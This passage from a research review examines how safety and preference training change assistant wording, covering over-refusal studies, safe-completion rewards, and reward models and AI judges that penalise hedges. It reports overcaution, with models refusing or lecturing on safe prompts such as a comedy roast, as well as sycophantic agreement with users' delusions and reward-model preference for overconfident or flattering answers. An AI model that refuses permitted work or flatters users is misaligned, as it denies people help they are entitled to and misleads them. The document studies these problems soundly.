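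Meta scored the six versions with its own reward models. Safety scores rose sharply with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta suggested that it already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline. Wrong refusals remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data, but they rose from 15% to 27% on 210 safe prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a Christmas crack recipe.

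Neither measure would detect an answer that only became preachier, but Meta's examples give some idea of how the wording changed. In one, a user asks for spicy jokes for a comedy roast.

| Safety data used | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | Insulting jokes |
| 1% | An insulting joke, then a warning not to hurt anyone's feelings |
| 10% | An insulting joke, then a reminder to keep it in good fun |
| 25% | A refusal, a short lecture on roasts, two mild jokes and the lecture again |
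| 50% | A refusal and general advice about clever humour, with no jokes |
| 100% | Much the same as at 50% |

In Meta's example, the model first adds a disclaimer, which takes nothing away from the user, and drops the jokes only with more training. If this pattern were common, a study of only lightly trained models would find softer prose with its content intact, while a study of heavily trained models would find content missing. But Meta chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

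In other examples, the responses change more abruptly. Meta asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. With half of the safety data or less, the model kept insulting pineapple as a topping. With all of it, the model declined the invitation and recommended respect for people who enjoy other toppings, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04. A few drops like that can easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of ordinary prompts.

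More caution did not always mean less information. Both versions were asked about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert. The version without safety data confidently described a spicy Thai dish of meat or fish, and the version with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with pans. Neither described the dessert, though the first response sounded more like an answer.

Another part of Meta's training could make answers vague. Meta had the model answer risky prompts with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it on those answers without the instruction. One user had asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without this step, the model said no and credited the cartoonist Thomas Nast, but with it the model only objected to political stereotyping. The second answer hardly hedges, but it leaves out the symbol's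 origin, which the user needed. Meta knew about the problem and kept the new answers only when its safety reward model scored them higher. That check could catch a less safe answer, but it did not test whether the answer still included the relevant facts.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran a similar experiment with far less data. They took 20,000 general instructions with answers, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, and trained three open models on each mixture. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the answers much less harmful. With 2,000, more than half of the answers to 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", showed exaggerated caution.

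Adding safety examples did not seem to affect the quality of ordinary answers. ChatGPT preferred answers from the version without safety examples to those of an older OpenAI model 30% of the time, and answers from the version with 2,000 safety examples 33% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Scores on three question-answering tests barely changed, but these tests mostly measure whether a model can pick the right option, so they wouldn't detect whether it now adds caveats to its answers.

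The safety examples contained plenty of softening. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the answers, most of which were refusals. One opens with an apology and "as an AI language model", and another advises the user to be kind and respectful even in challenging situations. The trained models could pick up that manner along with the refusals, and blunter example answers might produce equally safe models that sound quite different. Bianchi and colleagues didn't test this. They suspect that the exaggerated caution arose because the safety data had too few examples of innocent requests that look dangerous. If so, adding such examples might be an alternative to using less safety data.

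### Rewarding partial answers

Since then, developers have changed what they want from a safe answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives rather than just refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec set out what those companies want, but how their models actually write has to be measured.

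OpenAI has measured the effects of safe completion. In its older method, training rewarded a model for refusing when a request was harmful and complying when it wasn't. That made the model sensitive to how the user phrased a request. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details in reply to one question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused outright when a more suspicious wording asked for the same details. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, judged the answer instead of the request. Their reward is

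r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work, a topic on which the policy allows only a broad overview. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with reasons and tips for protecting a car | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
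| An overview of common methods | 0.8 | 1 | **0.8** |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets almost no reward. The overview already has a perfect safety score, so adding "perhaps" to it can raise the reward only through h, and only if the reward model for helpfulness scores hedged answers higher. Warnings can raise h more directly, because h also covers indirect help, such as explaining a risk or pointing to a safer option. A model trained this way could well write more cautionary advice than one that simply refuses.

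To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the aim of their safety training, not the amount. Both models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. Among safe answers, those from the safe-completion model scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than one point higher on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

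Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%; the rest were ties. GPT-5 did similarly well against o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

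This is good evidence that changing the aim of safety training can recover content without making answers more harmful, but weaker evidence about softening. A bare refusal scores 1 point, and a refusal with safety education or general guidance on well-being scores 2, so some of the improvement on malicious prompts could come from extra advice that the user didn't want. Yuan and colleagues did not count caveats. Their prompts were also all about sensitive topics, so we don't know how either model would have answered an ordinary question, such as one about faded paint.

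### Taking the harmlessness training away

Set side by side, these experiments contain surprisingly little evidence about wording.

| Experiment | Main measures | Evidence about wording |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues | Raters' choices, reward scores | Examples of stock reassurance |
| Audit of the Helpful and Harmless data, Chehbouni and colleagues | Refusals, detected by set phrases | A count of "sorry" |
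| Llama 2-Chat | Reward scores, wrong refusals | Selected examples |
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, Bianchi and colleagues | Harm, quality, refusals | Selected examples |
| Safe completion, Yuan and colleagues | Ratings of safety and helpfulness | Selected examples |

In 2026, researchers gave several helpful-only models and ordinary assistants messages in which a user described something painful, such as a breakup or a bereavement, and then asked an unrelated question. The ordinary assistants almost always expressed sympathy as well as answering, while many of the helpful-only models answered without mentioning the user's trouble. This fits the idea that harmlessness training makes a model gentler even when the question has nothing to do with harm. But both kinds of model answered the question, so the user lost no content when a model added sympathy.

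Instructing a helpful-only model to be compassionate brought back some of the sympathy in its responses. The model could apparently still write sympathetically but no longer did so by default.

Flattery was more persistent. Most of the helpful-only models supported users who expressed delusions. The researchers suspect that training a model never to refuse may also teach it never to contradict users. If so, removing harmlessness training would make this problem worse. Positive politeness includes both sympathy and agreement, so a single politeness score might not change even if the model became colder and more compliant.

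Some caution also remained. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and so, more surprisingly, did some base models that researchers had tuned only on mathematics conversations. The base models may have learned to refuse from their original training text, which now contains many examples of assistants refusing requests.

These comparisons do not cleanly isolate the effect of removing harmlessness training. The researchers made most of their own helpful-only models by training finished assistants further, and developers have not disclosed how they made most of the others. The missing sympathy could therefore be a side effect of the extra training, and a model that never had harmlessness training might be warmer.

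### Style training with no safety aim

Training can also unintentionally change how cautious a model is. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter, plainer Korean. The 519 training examples had no safety aim. After training, the median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and bullet points, which had been nearly universal, almost disappeared. Formal endings, which mark politeness in Korean, fell from 94% to 51% of the answers that had a scorable ending.

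The model also stopped giving many of its warnings. Han asked it for guidance on securities and looked for statements that Korean industry rules call for, such as warnings that investors may lose their principal and that deposit insurance doesn't cover the investment. The stricter of two automatic detectors found these statements 28% of the time before the style training and 6% afterwards. Such statements tell investors something important, whereas "I'm not a financial adviser" mostly protects the speaker.

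Most of the drop came from shorter answers. When Han told both models how long their answers should be, the gap shrank from about 22 percentage points to between 3 and 5 at 400 and 800 characters. At 100 and 200 characters it was too small to distinguish from zero, because the original model also left out the warnings when it had to be brief. Shorter answers don't have to lose the warnings, since a version trained on answers that contained them gave them about 94% of the time and still wrote less than the original model. A serious problem with these figures is that Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced which set of answers.

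Shortening answers may also remove hedges. As a control, Han cut the original long training answers to the length of the short ones, keeping only their openings. The share with a hedge fell from 52% to 24%, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 34% to 9%. The answers tended to commit to something first and qualify it later. A developer who rewards short answers for taste or cost could therefore be removing hedges too, and one who rewards long answers could be adding them. However, these percentages describe the training examples. Models trained on the shortened answers still wrote answers of about 1,300 characters, so the effect on their own hedging is unknown.

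Han then added a safety stage with 2,757 preference pairs about social groups. The test questions invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, so the correct reply was "unknown". The rate of stereotyped answers was about 9 percentage points lower than the original model's, almost entirely because the model answered less often, which was correct on these questions.

On 637 general prompts, the same safety stage changed the length and formality of answers very little. The median answer grew from 152 to 165 characters, and formal endings went from 51% to 52%. This is some of the best evidence that harmlessness training on a narrow topic need not make a model wordier or more formal elsewhere, though it comes from a single training run and Han did not count hedges in these answers. The safety stage did affect the prose in another way, since the share of answers containing stray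 non-Korean text rose from 5% to 21%.

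## Whether reward models and raters favour hedged answers

Han's model lost its warnings without anyone asking for that. Preference training could remove or add hedges in the same way if raters even slightly prefer answers without or with words like "perhaps".

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters choose the unhedged answer 52% of the time when two answers to a factual question are otherwise identical. A reward model that matches this rate exactly will score the unhedged answer ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08, higher.

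How far training pushes on that gap depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If training maximised its objective fully, the odds of hedging would change like this:

odds after = odds before × exp(−0.08/β)

| β | Share of answers with the hedge after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 17% |
| 0.02 | 2% |

When β is small, the hedge nearly disappears, even though raters chose it almost half the time. Training would amplify a slight preference for hedges in the same way. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the effect in practice will usually be smaller than the table shows.

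The reward model can also exaggerate what raters like before reinforcement learning begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon, length, list formatting, flattery or vagueness, and compared people's choices with a reward model's. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

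### Zhou and colleagues on expressions of doubt

Research on hedges in preference training largely starts with *Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024). They gave nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice exam questions, using 49 prompts. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Across the other 48 prompts, most of which asked the model to say how sure it was, 20% of answers contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a weakener, their term for an epistemic hedge. Nearly half of the answers with strengtheners were wrong.

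An answer without a hedge comes across as confident. In a trivia game, 25 people decided whether to rely on an assistant's answer or look it up later. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers worded to sound more certain, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

To find out where the confidence came from, Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one trained with human feedback. The first two produced more weakeners than strengtheners, and the third produced more strengtheners. LLaMA-2's base and chat models differed in a similar way, but the chat models had been through both fine-tuning and preference training. Only the GPT-3 comparison therefore suggests that human feedback in particular caused the change, and OpenAI may have changed other things between those models. Among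 the deployed models, the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and Claude Instant were exceptions, using more weakeners than strengtheners.

They then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small language model. It scored replies to 183 questions about capital cities, and the replies were worded with 30 phrases that language models commonly use.

| Kind of reply | Example | Average score |
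|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 |
| Weakener | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 |

Under the usual formula, a gap of 5.89 points means a plain statement would be preferred to a weakened one 99.7% of the time. Strengtheners also lowered the score by more than 3 points, so the reward model was not simply favouring boldness.

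The raters' preferences were much milder than the reward model's. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train the model, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

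Zhou and colleagues call this a human bias against uncertainty. That may be right, but the paired texts differed in more than their hedges. If models hedge more when their answers are more likely to be wrong, raters could have rejected the hedged texts for their errors. The reward model would then have learned to associate "I'm not sure" with bad answers and given lower scores to good answers that contained it.

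### Tests on other reward models

Experiments that change only how confident an answer sounds avoid this problem. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of an answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even if the benchmark marked the answer as the worse of a pair.

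Leng and colleagues also found that models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while their fine-tuned predecessors used more of it. They then tried changing the reward. One of their methods scores an answer without its confidence statement and adjusts the result:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score and s is its stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, an answer 1 point above average gains 0.8 points and an answer 1 point below average loses 0.8. A second method retrains the reward model to favour high confidence only on good answers. Both methods brought stated confidence closer to accuracy than ordinary training did, without making the models less accurate overall. A control that used the same prompts with the old reward model did worse, which is good evidence that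 the reward causes at least some of the overconfidence.

However, a number at the end of an answer is not quite a hedge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to repeating the original test. It used the same DeBERTa reward model and four newer ones, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard, and its hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The table shows how much less often each reward model ranked a right answer above a wrong one when only the right answer was hedged.

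| Reward model | Drop in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 |

The bias is therefore larger in all four of the newer reward models. Its size also depends on the test. On questions it could answer, DeBERTa favoured the plain version of the right answer only 64% to 79% of the time, whereas its scores for capital cities suggest it would do so almost always.

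A good reward model should score the plain version of an answer higher when the answer is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. The models tested mostly scored the plain version higher in both cases. On school maths problems, the four newer models gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score less than 6% of the time.

Fein and colleagues removed most of this bias. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, then subtracted that component before scoring. The penalty fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Evidently, reward models do not need to penalise this phrase to score answers accurately.

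The same technique did not work for excessive agreement. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, it favoured agreement between 24% and 63% of the time. Attempts to reduce this also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. So a reward model can penalise doubt and still reward agreeing with the user.

### People and AI judges

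Developers increasingly use language models as judges, assuming they choose roughly as people would. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this assumption using hedged answers. AI judges received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The table covers correct answers written by GPT-4.

| AI judge | Accepted when plain | Accepted with a weakener |
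|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Nine people did the same task on a sample of 100 answers, with three people seeing each version. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on weakened ones. A judge might reasonably read some of the stronger weakeners, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as declining to answer, but these people evidently read the rest of the sentence and did not take it that way.

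The effect of hedging depends on the task as well as the judge. When GPT-4o had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, adding a weakener to the correct one lowered its accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%. The people in this study checked facts against a reference. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' datasets chose the text they thought better, often without a reference, so they had more reason to take a hedge as a sign of quality.

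A rater or reward model that penalises doubt can still accept answers with little content. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the vague answer says without hedging that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health", but omits the specific answer's explanation that exercise lowers inflammation by reducing visceral fat. Reward models chose such vague answers more often than people did and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the comparisons. AI judges also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Training a model on such preferences could therefore make it sound sure and pleasant while its answers lose content.

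### An AI judge that favours hedges

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues found the opposite preference in a November 2026 experiment on models that describe pictures, reported in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*. They edited 96 answers from the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B by fixed rules, without changing the claims about the picture. For example, "It is empty" became "It appears to be empty". They also added a closing sentence of filler to each answer, and an opening phrase about the visual information in the image unless it already had one.

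Three AI judges, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the edited answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher, on averages between 2.1 and 2.4. The padding alone might have raised the scores, so this does not isolate the effect of hedging.

The training data give more direct evidence. Liang and colleagues examined pairs of similar-length image descriptions that GPT-4V had rated. The preferred descriptions contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. When the researchers instead used the image model's internal features to label pairs by how well the text matched the image, the ratio was 1.02. The imbalance therefore seems to come from GPT-4V's ratings rather than from better descriptions generally containing more hedges.

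They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on pairs that GPT-4V's ratings had labelled, and counted hedges on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Hedges before | Hedges after | Answers with a hedge, before | Answers with a hedge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

Overall, hedges rose about 2.3 times. The counts are totals rather than rates per word, so longer answers could explain part of the increase. They also include words such as "indicating" and "slightly", which don't always express doubt.

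Although the trained model hedged more, it mentioned slightly more of what was in the AMBER pictures, with coverage rising from 51.8% to 54.3%. The share of answers with an invented object fell from 35.6% to 32.7%. Training on the match between text and image reduced that share much further, to 17.2%, but coverage also fell, to 48.0%.

### Why the direction differs

| Study | Judge | Task | Typical hedge | Effect of the hedge |
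|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Reward model | Naming capitals | "I'm not sure, maybe" | Much lower score |
| Fein and colleagues | Five reward models | Exam and reasoning questions | "I'm not entirely sure" | Lower score |
| *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* | AI judges | Checking short answers | "I'm not sure" | Usually more rejections |
| *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* | People | Checking short answers | "I'm not sure" | Almost none |
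| Liang and colleagues | AI judges | Describing pictures | "Appears to be" | Higher score, with padding added |

The type of task is a more plausible explanation than newer judges. A question about a country's capital has one short answer, and doubt makes that answer less useful. In a picture description, the main fault is inventing something, and "there appears to be a dog" is harder to call false than "there is a dog". Newer judges are probably not the whole explanation, because recent reward models still penalise doubt on exam questions.

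A speaker who says "I'm not sure" admits ignorance, while one who says "appears to be" presents a claim as a careful observation. In Hyland's terms, "appears to be" can look like a hedge that makes the claim more accurate, even when a fixed rule inserted it.

Developers can also tell a judge how to score hedges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, lists "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty in its instructions for AI annotators. The annotators are told to assess whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness, so an appropriate hedge can raise the honesty score. A judge may not follow such instructions, but they give developers a way to reward hedging only where it is appropriate.

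No study in the table varies the judge, task and hedge separately. A researcher could settle much of this by adding each hedge, "I'm not sure, but" and "appears to be", to both exam answers and picture descriptions, without padding, and having the same judges score them all.

### Factual doubt and social caution

These results suggest a way to reconcile complaints that assistants are too cautious with evidence that they are overconfident. Preference training as a whole might remove expressions of doubt about facts, while its harmlessness part adds sympathy, disclaimers and reluctance to offend. A model could then give dates with too much confidence and still be too timid to criticise a landlord.

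The first half of this idea has decent support for short factual questions in text, but it did not hold in the picture experiment. LLaMA-2's chat models had extensive safety training, yet overall they still moved from weakeners towards strengtheners. Either that training added little doubt to their exam answers, or the rest of post-training outweighed its effect.

Whether reward models favour face-saving language remains mostly a guess. The tests used epistemic hedges or confidence scores, and left out apologies, disclaimers and hedges that soften criticism. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" as an example of softened criticism. A reward model that penalises "I'm not sure it's Nouakchott" might well reward that sentence.

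In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that human feedback rewards both courtesy and unjustified confidence, because raters dislike rudeness, refusals and admissions of ignorance. His argument is conceptual, with no new measurements. He also treats all preference data alike, although Anthropic's early crowdworkers often rewarded evasive answers when they compared answers only for harm.

Some social softening may come from the helpfulness data. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness examples taught the models to go along with users. But they did not train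 on the two kinds of data separately or count hedges, so their experiment cannot show whether helpfulness data causes softening.

A test of a reward model trained on harmlessness labels alone is still missing. Researchers could train one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another on its harmlessness comparisons, using the same number of pairs and the same starting model. Both would then score an ordinary answer, such as the advice about the deposit, with and without an added "probably", an expression of sympathy or a disclaimer. If the neat explanation is right, the helpfulness model should penalise "probably" and the harmlessness model should reward the sympathy and the disclaimer. If the helpfulness model rewards the sympathy and the disclaimer just as much, harmlessness labels are not needed to explain the softness.

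## Corpus comparisons of base models, tuned models and people

If preference training makes assistants hedge more or less, the effect should be visible in their writing. Corpus linguists look for such effects by counting features of the language across many comparable texts.

### How corpus linguists measure style

Much of this research uses a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. He chose 67 features that a program can find in English text, such as nouns, contractions and past-tense verbs. Four of these features relate directly to hedging. The descriptions below follow *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), with examples about the tenant's flat.

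| Feature | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Probability or uncertainty | "The paint is **sort of** faded" |
| Downtoner | Weaker force | "The fading **barely** shows" |
| Possibility modal | Possibility | "He **might** repay you" |
| Emphatic | Certainty | "The fading **really** shows" |

The program counts each feature and divides by the length of the text, usually to give a rate per thousand words. One text can therefore contain more hedges than another but have a lower rate. The blunt answer to the tenant contains two hedges in 55 words, or about 36 per thousand. An answer from another assistant that was four times as long and contained five hedges would have a rate of about 23 per thousand.

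| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 55 | 220 |
| Hedges | 2 | 5 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 36 | 23 |
| Claims | 5 | 10 |
| Share of claims with a hedge | 40% | 50% |

The long answer contains more hedges for the tenant to read, but its hedge rate is lower. The share of claims with a hedge is probably the best measure of how noncommittal an answer is, but someone must first decide what counts as a claim. A program can calculate a hedge rate without that step.

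The categories are also rough. Biber's possibility modals include "can", so the blunt answer has three of them, or about 55 per thousand words, although none expresses doubt. For example, "You can go to small claims court" is plain advice.

Biber then used factor analysis, which finds groups of features that rise and fall together, to identify six dimensions of style. The first runs from "involved" writing, which is close to conversation, to "informational" writing, which is dense with facts. Each feature has a loading, a weight that shows how strongly it goes with a dimension. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reprints Biber's loadings. On the first dimension, nouns (−0.80) are on the informational side. Possibility modals (0.50) are on the involved side, along with hedges, emphatics, contractions, "I" and "you". In ordinary English, then,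 conversational texts tend to hedge more than dense ones.

A text's score on a dimension combines its feature rates using these loadings, after expressing each rate as a distance from the average. Take a text with possibility modals one standard deviation above average, nouns two above, and everything else average. Its score is

0.50 × 1 − 0.80 × 2 = −1.1

so it comes out as informational even though it uses "might" and "could" more than most texts do. A shift along the dimension is therefore a reason to expect fewer hedges, but it can't replace counting them.

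### Models that continue a human text

One fair way to compare people with models is to give a model the start of a text and compare its continuation with what the author wrote next. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues did this in *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (2025), using 12,000 human texts from academic papers, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts (as listed in Reinhart, *Writing to learn or learning to write?*, 2025). They gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and base and tuned versions of Llama 3) 500 words of each text and had them write the next 500. They told the tuned models to keep the original's style, tone and diction.

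According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025), the tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "killing all on board", two to five times as often as people. They used nominalizations, nouns made from other words, such as "justification", 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier using only 66 of Biber's linguistic features correctly identified which of the seven sources a text came from 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The base Llama models wrote more like people than the tuned ones did, so post-training seems to cause much of the difference.

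Reinhart's talk describes the tuned style as denser and more formal, even though half the genres were stories, speech or scripts. The talk also covers a smaller study, in which an overlapping team had GPT-3.5 write introductions to beginners' data analysis reports and compared them with students' and published introductions. Students were more emphatic than experts. GPT-3.5 used more nouns and longer words and showed "less modulation of confidence". That would be an unlikely description of a model that hedged everything, although the phrase presumably covers emphatics as well as hedges.

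Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models, using a corpus of contemporary British English. People's own style also drifts within a text. The second parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. The researchers therefore divided each model's average shift on a dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. They then combined the six results into one distance from human style:

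B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

where b₁ to b₆ are the adjusted shifts. The base version of Llama 3.1 had the best score, with a distance about as large as that between two parts of one human text. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well. It is a useful comparison because OpenAI trained it before text written by other language models became common in training data.

Most models made the texts less involved and more informational. They also raised the texts' scores for explicit reference, which increase with nominalizations and relative clauses and decrease with words such as "here" and "now". On the Czech version of the test, which has its own dimensions, most models became more factual and less attitudinal and addressed the reader less. The impersonal style is therefore not limited to English, though there was no working base model for comparison in Czech.

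Two further results weaken the case that post-training explains all of these differences. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 once with a short instruction and once with the long standard instructions that OpenAI gave ChatGPT. With the long instructions, its style grouped with GPT-4 and GPT-4o rather than with its output from the short instruction, although the weights were the same. They also compared GPT-3.5's chat and completion modes and found that the style shifted mainly in fiction and changed little in press and academic texts. A tuned model's news report may look quite human simply because news is already formal.

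### Models that write from a description

A model that continues 500 words of human prose has a good example to follow, which users asking for advice don't usually provide. Nieth and colleagues gave seven tuned models only a description of the text to write, such as a headline or details of the speakers, and compared the results with five kinds of human writing: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news.

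All seven models differed from people in every genre, and the differences were much larger than those between two samples of human writing. The models used longer words throughout. They also used more nominalizations and participial clauses, except for the two Qwen models in stories. They used more ordinary nouns than people did in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but fewer in academic writing.

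The models were especially poor at imitating conversation. Every model's dialogues were less involved than real ones, and a simple classifier could separate the two with 99% accuracy. In how-to articles, people scored higher than the models on the dimension Biber called overt persuasion, which includes words such as "must" and "should" as well as clauses with "if". Fewer of those words would make the models' instructions softer, while fewer "if" clauses would make them less conditional, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

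In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) looked only at news. They compared opening paragraphs from the New York Times with paragraphs by base models released before October 2023 and by newer tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They gave each model the article's headline and first three words.

| Source | Average sentence length, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
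|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Older base models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Newer tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |

The tuned models used the extra length for adjectives, participial phrases and coordinated nouns, which Gude and colleagues say add "volume to the output but not necessarily content". The tuned models also gave fewer names, dates and measurements. One of their sentences cites unnamed critics who think a policy "could lead to increased tensions". An example from the base models names a senator and a news outlet and gives a sum of $650 million.

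This is a loss of specific content without much hedging, which is close to what users complain about. However, a model given only a headline has no source for the names and figures, and the base models may have made theirs up. Gude and colleagues suspect that the newer models leave such details out to avoid errors. That would be caution about accuracy, which has little to do with avoiding offence or danger. The prompts also differed. The tuned models were told to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of about two or three sentences, so they may have packed more into each sentence.

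### What happens to people's own essays

When a model edits a person's draft, the person has already supplied the facts and the opinion, so missing information is a weaker explanation for vagueness. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with comments from a human expert. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the essays using the comments, and the study compared their revisions with the students' own.

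| Change from the first draft | Students' revisions | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |

Even when the researchers asked for only the necessary corrections, the models removed much of the first-person language. Their general revisions used more emotional words, with positive ones increasing by 37% to 54% and negative ones by 24% to 38%.

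In their examples, the models remove hedges as well as firm opinions. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, and Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, dropped the "perhaps". Another student conceded that both sides had valid points before supporting the cars, and GPT-5 mini removed the concession but kept the conclusion. But when Gemini expanded a student's paragraph about Google's research, it added that the technology presents "a complex dual potential", which takes no position. Because the researchers chose these examples to show distortion, we can't tell from them which kind of change is more common.

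In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) found a similar formality in scientific writing. They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 paragraphs from research papers, using requests such as "Please polish the following text". The new versions used longer and more complex words and a narrower vocabulary. But twenty experts in the field found the edited text easier to understand and more exciting.

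The strongest sign of lost commitment comes from an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, who asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o mini. Among the 27 who had the model write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%. An essay can be neutral without hedges like "perhaps", so counting hedges could miss the change completely.

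The participants chose how much to rely on the model. People with no strong view about money may have been happier to let it write for them, so some of their essays might have been neutral without it. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which essays were neutral. The result is suggestive, but randomly assigning people to heavy use would be a better test.

### Direct counts of hedges

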